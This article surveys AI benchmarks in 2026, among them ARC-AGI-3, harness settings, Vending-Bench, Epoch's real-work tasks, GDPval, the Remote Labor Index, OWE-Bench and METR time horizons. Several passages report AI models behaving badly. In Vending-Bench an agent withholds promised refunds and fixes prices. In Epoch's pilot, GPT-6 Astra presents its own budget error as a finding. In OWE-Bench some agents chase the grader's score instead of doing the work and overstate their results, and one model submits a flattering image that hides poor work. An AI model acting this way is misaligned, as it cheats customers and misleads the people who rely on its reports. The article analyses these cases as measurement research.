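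The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that it had seen ARC data in training, but it doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 handmade games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. It has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by experiment. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

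Like ARC's puzzles, the games require only basic notions, so the designers ruled out letters, numbers and cultural symbols. To check that two games were really different, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that players would not beat the later levels by luck alone.

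Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leakage. The last 55 are for the contest, where entries run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the foundation deliberately gave them different mechanics. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

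A total of 486 people tried the candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and were asked to stop after about 20 minutes on any one game. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try.

This is what the foundation means when it writes that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. But the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so some people may have given up on games they could have finished. The small bonus gave them a reason to move on to an easier game.

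### The action-efficiency score

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even). If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

level score = min( 1.15, (h/a)² )

and a level that the agent does not complete scores 0. (The paper's printed equation squares the 1.15 as well, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Squaring makes waste expensive. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking, running code and other steps that do not change the game are free.

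Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels,

game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ to Sₙ are the level scores. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, and the final result is the average over all games.

In a game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21, an agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. An agent that finishes all six levels but always needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Many people would call the second agent more capable, because it worked out the whole game. The score reflects the foundation's view that intelligence lies in how little experience a system needs. People who care mainly about whether the job gets done may prefer to see completion rates too.

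The "human level" baseline is also higher than the average person's performance, because it excludes everyone who failed a level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the rest.

### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. If every game had six levels, an agent could get that score by completing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about one game in ten. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two leading models. The table shows later scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the foundation's common test software, and the last column gives the higher score that some models reached with different software.

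| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness changed slightly when ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite models to write notes for later turns, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a score of 1.5% for that model. The scores in the first row therefore come from slightly less favourable conditions than the rest, but this can hardly explain a rise from 0.5% to 81.2%.

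ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%. The model wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

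An agent that uses few actions can still use a lot of money and computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra could also consider any number of possible moves before making one, without lowering its score.

Smaller models remain far behind on the games. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.8%. The games no longer separate the best models from one another, but they still show a large gap between those models and others that do well on the static puzzles.

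### The offline contest

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. That track's top prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

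These entries ran without internet access and on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's running leaderboard. The system used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and had nine hours for the whole test. The agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It doesn't update the model's weights on the test games, so everything it learns during a game is in those files and its current context.

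*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a contest entry that did less well, with an official score of 16.53 on the hidden games. It argues that the main difficulty is perception, not planning. The foundation had reached the opposite conclusion about commercial models, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same grids of numbers with suitable software around it. Both conclusions could be right, since the contest's limits rule out the largest models.

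### The harness dispute

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, OpenAI suspected a problem with the harness, the software that runs the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and its brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

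OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder, hidden games, although some news coverage compared the two models' scores directly.

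The foundation kept its interface plain because it wanted to compare all models on the same terms and thought that a generally intelligent system should not need special help with a new task. It had also seen how misleading such help can be. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

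Keeping a model's reasoning is a different kind of help because it gives the model no hints about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, and asked only that testers report the settings and the cost. Since September the foundation has published both kinds of score, and it calls the second set-up the "provider adapter".

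GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because the harness keeps a model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. With no reasoning effort, the model has to do its thinking in the visible reply, while at low effort it would do some of that thinking privately and lose it. If so, the standard score partly reflects how well a model writes down what it will need later.

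That skill may matter to someone who moves work between models or wants people to be able to follow an agent's reasoning. A customer who uses Astra through OpenAI's own products will get something closer to the adapter's result. Models can also rank differently on the two scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness, but trails it by 97.7% to 100% on the highest listed scores.

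The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness was eight times Sol's score from two months earlier. Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, even with the same two settings that the adapter uses. The harness explains why Astra scored 99.9% rather than 62.7%, but not most of the difference between Astra and Sol.

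### Test preparation or real progress?

A rise in benchmark scores from below 1% to 100% in eight months raises the suspicion that developers trained for the benchmark. The best evidence against simple memorisation is that the winning contest system scored 72.56% on hidden games that were kept offline and that entrants could not see. But the contest provides little evidence about preparation for this type of game, because entrants built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

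The evidence on commercial models has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. These models are general products, and the adapter's settings contain nothing about the games. However, the foundation has used the same 55 semi-private games since March, and every test sends them to the developer's servers. OpenAI had already processed them in tests of at least three models before Astra. There is no sign that any company trained on the games, but they would count as leaked under the strict rule that Sculley and colleagues proposed for competitions.

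Preparation with similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation wanted its official scores to cover only systems that nobody had specially prepared, but it can enforce this only for the harness, not for a model's training. A developer could generate thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and train a model to explore them efficiently. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the static puzzles. In the six months before Astra's release, every large developer knew the games' format and had 25 free examples.

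Still, such training would have to teach something fairly general. The hidden games have different mechanics from the public ones, and an agent that had only learned the format would waste actions searching for the goal, but Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person who succeeded. Other results also suggest that models had this ability before any special training could explain it. *Schema* (2026) presents a harness that helps existing models write down an environment's rules as a program. The harness reached 72.9% on the public games, and the paper concludes that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. This is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games would be, because those games are public.

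Most likely, the models became much better at working out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, and some unknown part of the gain is specific to games of this type. This would be progress even if developers had aimed for it. It is unclear how far the skill extends, because all 135 games share the same grid and controls, and nothing happens in them until the player moves. A strong test of transfer would still hide the rules but change the rest, for example by letting events continue while the agent thinks, or by having the same action sometimes produce different results.

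The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of artificial general intelligence, and points out that its own games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a tightly bounded format. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, reached a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, something he had argued for years that AI systems need to do. But he called the robustness of this ability the key question and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote this within a day of the launch and described it as very tentative. The scores of later models do not settle the question, because they come from the same games.

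The foundation is working on a successor. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Longer games and a simulated business

Commercial games take far longer to play than ARC-AGI-3's and were not designed to test AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 7.8% in July, had completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen and had also beaten the card game Slay the Spire. These wins support OpenAI's complaint that the 7.8% understated the model's ability, but they are weak evidence of learning from scratch because many guides to both games are available online. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

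Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data end, is a more informative case. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, showed Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. Sol could not have memorised that challenge or read about the finished game, but it could have known the first game well. A sequel tests a player's ability to adapt old knowledge more than its ability to discover unknown rules.

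Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, is more open-ended. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business: it finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, from 2025, the best model earned more on average than a human player but was unreliable. All the models had runs that went off course, for instance because the agent treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, and some of these runs never recovered. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

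The second version simulates a full year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous record holder. A month later the same model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. It could run a fairly complicated business when it knew the goal, but on the standard harness it made almost no progress in small games without instructions. The bank balance also has no natural maximum within easy reach, and Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than Opus 4.6's average.

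Some of the model's profit came from conduct that a real owner would not want. Andon Labs found that it promised customers refunds but did not send them, and that in a version with several competing agents it arranged to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. Every unpaid refund raised the score, because the simulation counted the money saved but could not account for the customers, regulators or lawsuits that a real business would face.

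## Measurements on real work

No simulation can include everything that matters in a job. Researchers can instead give agents tasks that employers or clients already pay for, and have someone who knows the job decide whether the result is good enough to use. They can then check whether the models with the best benchmark scores also produce the most usable work.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, drafting short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centers and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

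Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. They consider this a failure, because Epoch would reject such work from an employee or send it back for revision. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

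*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

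A model can meet an average of 82% of the requirements without finishing any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. In practice a model that meets one requirement is probably more likely to meet the others, which would raise that figure.

The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They are also only three points apart on an index from another tester, Artificial Analysis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). One possible reason is that a single index hides differences between fields, even though most benchmark scores share a strong general factor. In the previous generation of models, for example, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164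 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Chance is another possible reason. Suppose two models attempt 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between their scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference then has a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so a 17-point lead would be barely distinguishable from a tie. The tasks also all come from one research organisation, and the ranking could differ at a law firm or a factory.

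Epoch also removes tasks that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, not to everything Epoch's staff do.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other tests draw on a wider range of jobs. The table compares three of them.

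| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | OWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 26 engineering tasks |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had completed them for clients | Experts wrote them |
| Time | 7 hours on average for a professional | 29 hours on average for a freelancer | Agents have 4 to 18 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI work with human work | People compare AI work with human work | Software measures performance on hidden cases |
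| Leading result | 74% as good or better (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% as good or better (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 54.6% of the way from a starting solution to an estimated ceiling (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and chose occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a possible client. Experts compare a professional's work with a model's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. The leading model at the 2025 launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 47% of comparisons, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

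The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses past projects from the freelance site Upwork, including product animations, musical arrangements and interior designs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Scale AI gives a median value of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours, so a few large projects raise the average value. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

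GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to the Remote Labor Index's longer projects and to models' general weakness at multimedia work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects had to be checkable by eye or ear, so they lean heavily towards pictures, video and sound. A company that wants reports would reasonably care about a different score from one that wants animations.

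Both tests also leave out much of an ordinary job. The agent gets all the information it needs in a single request and submits one result, with no chance to ask what the client meant or respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect a high score to be better evidence that an agent can be a useful assistant than that it can replace someone in a whole job. APEX-Agents, another test they reviewed, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects to the agent's workspace to be more realistic. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law, and the best model scored 30% in February 2026.

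The Remote Labor Index's top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Because the index uses a sample of 240 projects, the latest score has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise. But the agents' setup also improved. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the latest round, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

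Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, had $50. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token and would have used up $50 on most projects before finishing. The higher limit is fair, but a client with only $50 to spend on a project might not see the same gap between the two models.

### OWE-Bench

*OWE-Bench* comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts, and covers software, machine learning, scientific computing and physical engineering. One task gives an agent up to eight hours to design an electric aircraft, which a private simulator then flies in 34 conditions that the agent has not seen. The software that grades the work measures quantities such as speed, cost or accuracy. It converts a result r into

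score = (r − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The baseline is the result of the solution the agent starts with, and the ceiling is an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 44.2%. The 95% interval for Fable's lead runs from 3.7 to 17.1 points, so the lead is fairly secure on this kind of task. The scores depend heavily on how the builders selected the tasks. They rejected a task if a leading agent got, on average, two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, and kept only 26 of roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. An agent that scores 54.6% here might do much better on typical engineering work.

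For an employer, the most useful result is that agents judge their own work badly. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases the agents could test than on the hidden ones. The gap was 10.6 points even where both sets of cases came from the same source. Agents asked to forecast their scores on the hidden cases overestimated them by an average of 21 points. About one in seven software attempts passed every check available to the agent but scored zero on the hidden cases.

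The 14 models ranked nearly the same on visible and hidden cases, with a correlation of 0.96, much as models had on the old and new ImageNet pictures. The exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose visible scores were 35 points too high and would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. In a follow-up experiment on two tasks, agents were given an extra hour and told to validate every change. They resubmitted their work unaltered more often, but their hidden scores did not improve.

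Few agents tried to exploit the grader. Language models read the records of all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each suspected exploit that counted towards the total. This review found that in 38 attempts (1.3%) the agent had pursued the score without doing the intended engineering. Only eight of these attempts had earned any score. Setting those eight scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no rankings.

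This rate is far below some models' violation rates on SWE-bench Pro, though the two audits used different tasks and counting rules. It is probably lower partly because a separate system graded each solution with its own copy of the checking code, and tampering never raised a score.

*OWE-Bench* also shows how much a deadline can affect scores. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when agents had at most an eighth of the normal time, but trailed it by 10 points when they had the full time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when told it had eight hours instead of four, though most of its eight-hour runs finished within four hours. It apparently planned less work for the shorter deadline. Testers therefore have to report the time limit as well as the computing budget.

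### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to express ability in units that people can relate to. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds at each one. It then fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts 50% success. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of it as a one-hour model. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, because it may finish such a task in minutes.

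In its first results, published in March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail, so it couldn't precisely estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

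Critics also question how well the tasks represent real work. Most have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much paid work lacks. The human completion times often come from skilled people who are new to the project, and METR found that such people could take several times as long as the project's maintainers, so a four-hour horizon could correspond to less than an hour of a maintainer's work.

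A more basic objection is that task length may not be a good measure of difficulty outside software. The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken freelancers, and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but beyond current models, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes models minutes. When the curve is flat, β is close to zero and h has no useful meaning. Time horizons may still summarize progress on METR's software tasks well, but a 14-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of any office job.

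### Effects on people who use AI

All these tests measure what an agent can produce by itself. Studies of AI at work measure how people's output changes when they use it, which also depends on how well they choose tasks for it and how long they spend checking the results.

In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The random assignment makes this good evidence for that group, but the trial involved few developers and AI tools from early 2025. Developers who know a project less well might benefit more from AI.

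Trials of this kind become harder to run as AI tools become more useful. When METR began a follow-up later that year, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks on which they expected it to help most. For developers who returned from the first trial, METR estimated that AI reduced their time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit.

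Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A gap this large could arise even if all the extra code is good. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total work per release falls by about 23%, and the same team can make 30% more releases. Another possible explanation is that the extra code has little value. The two figures don't show which explanation is right, but they show why a model's coding score poorly predicts how much more software a company will ship.

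### What realism costs

Tests on real work are more relevant to the decisions employers face, but they are expensive. At list prices, running each of *OWE-Bench*'s 26 tasks eight times cost about $22,000 with Fable 5.2 and about $49,000 with GPT-6 Astra, excluding hardware. The Remote Labor Index also requires people to inspect 240 sets of files for every model.

Using a model to judge the work would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge correctly ranked two newer models above the earlier systems but greatly overestimated their success. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Judging a project properly requires opening its files in professional software and inspecting them, which current agents still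 do poorly.

Results are also hard to repeat. GDPval lets agents search the web, where pages disappear. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has now passed. A model asked to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025 can now look up what happened.

Rankings from different tests can also conflict. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while Fable 5.2 was well ahead on Epoch's tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and left out government and real estate. Either choice is defensible, depending on who will use the results. An average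 over a whole economy is of little use to a chip designer, but GDPx would be a poor guide for a government office.

### Real work as a target

Developers can prepare for these tests as they do for others. The organisers of the Remote Labor Index have published only 10 of its 240 projects, which limits outside scrutiny, as with other unpublished tests. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info". Mercor has released every task in *OWE-Bench* along with the agents' records. It put a marker string in every file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data if they choose to.

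Keeping tasks private would not prevent a developer from training for the judges' preferences. Human evaluation is too slow and expensive for large-scale training, so a developer that wanted more wins on freelance projects would probably use an automated judge. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was untextured and badly formed. A judge that evaluates only the picture would reward this submission. Training against such a judge could raise the acceptance rate without producing more work that a client could use.

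Measures of deployed use also become unreliable once managers set targets for them. Code changes are easy to count and AI can produce them with little effort, so a company that rewards its developers for the number of changes could get the 180% increase in activity with an even smaller increase in releases than 30%. If releases become the target, a team can split one update into three.
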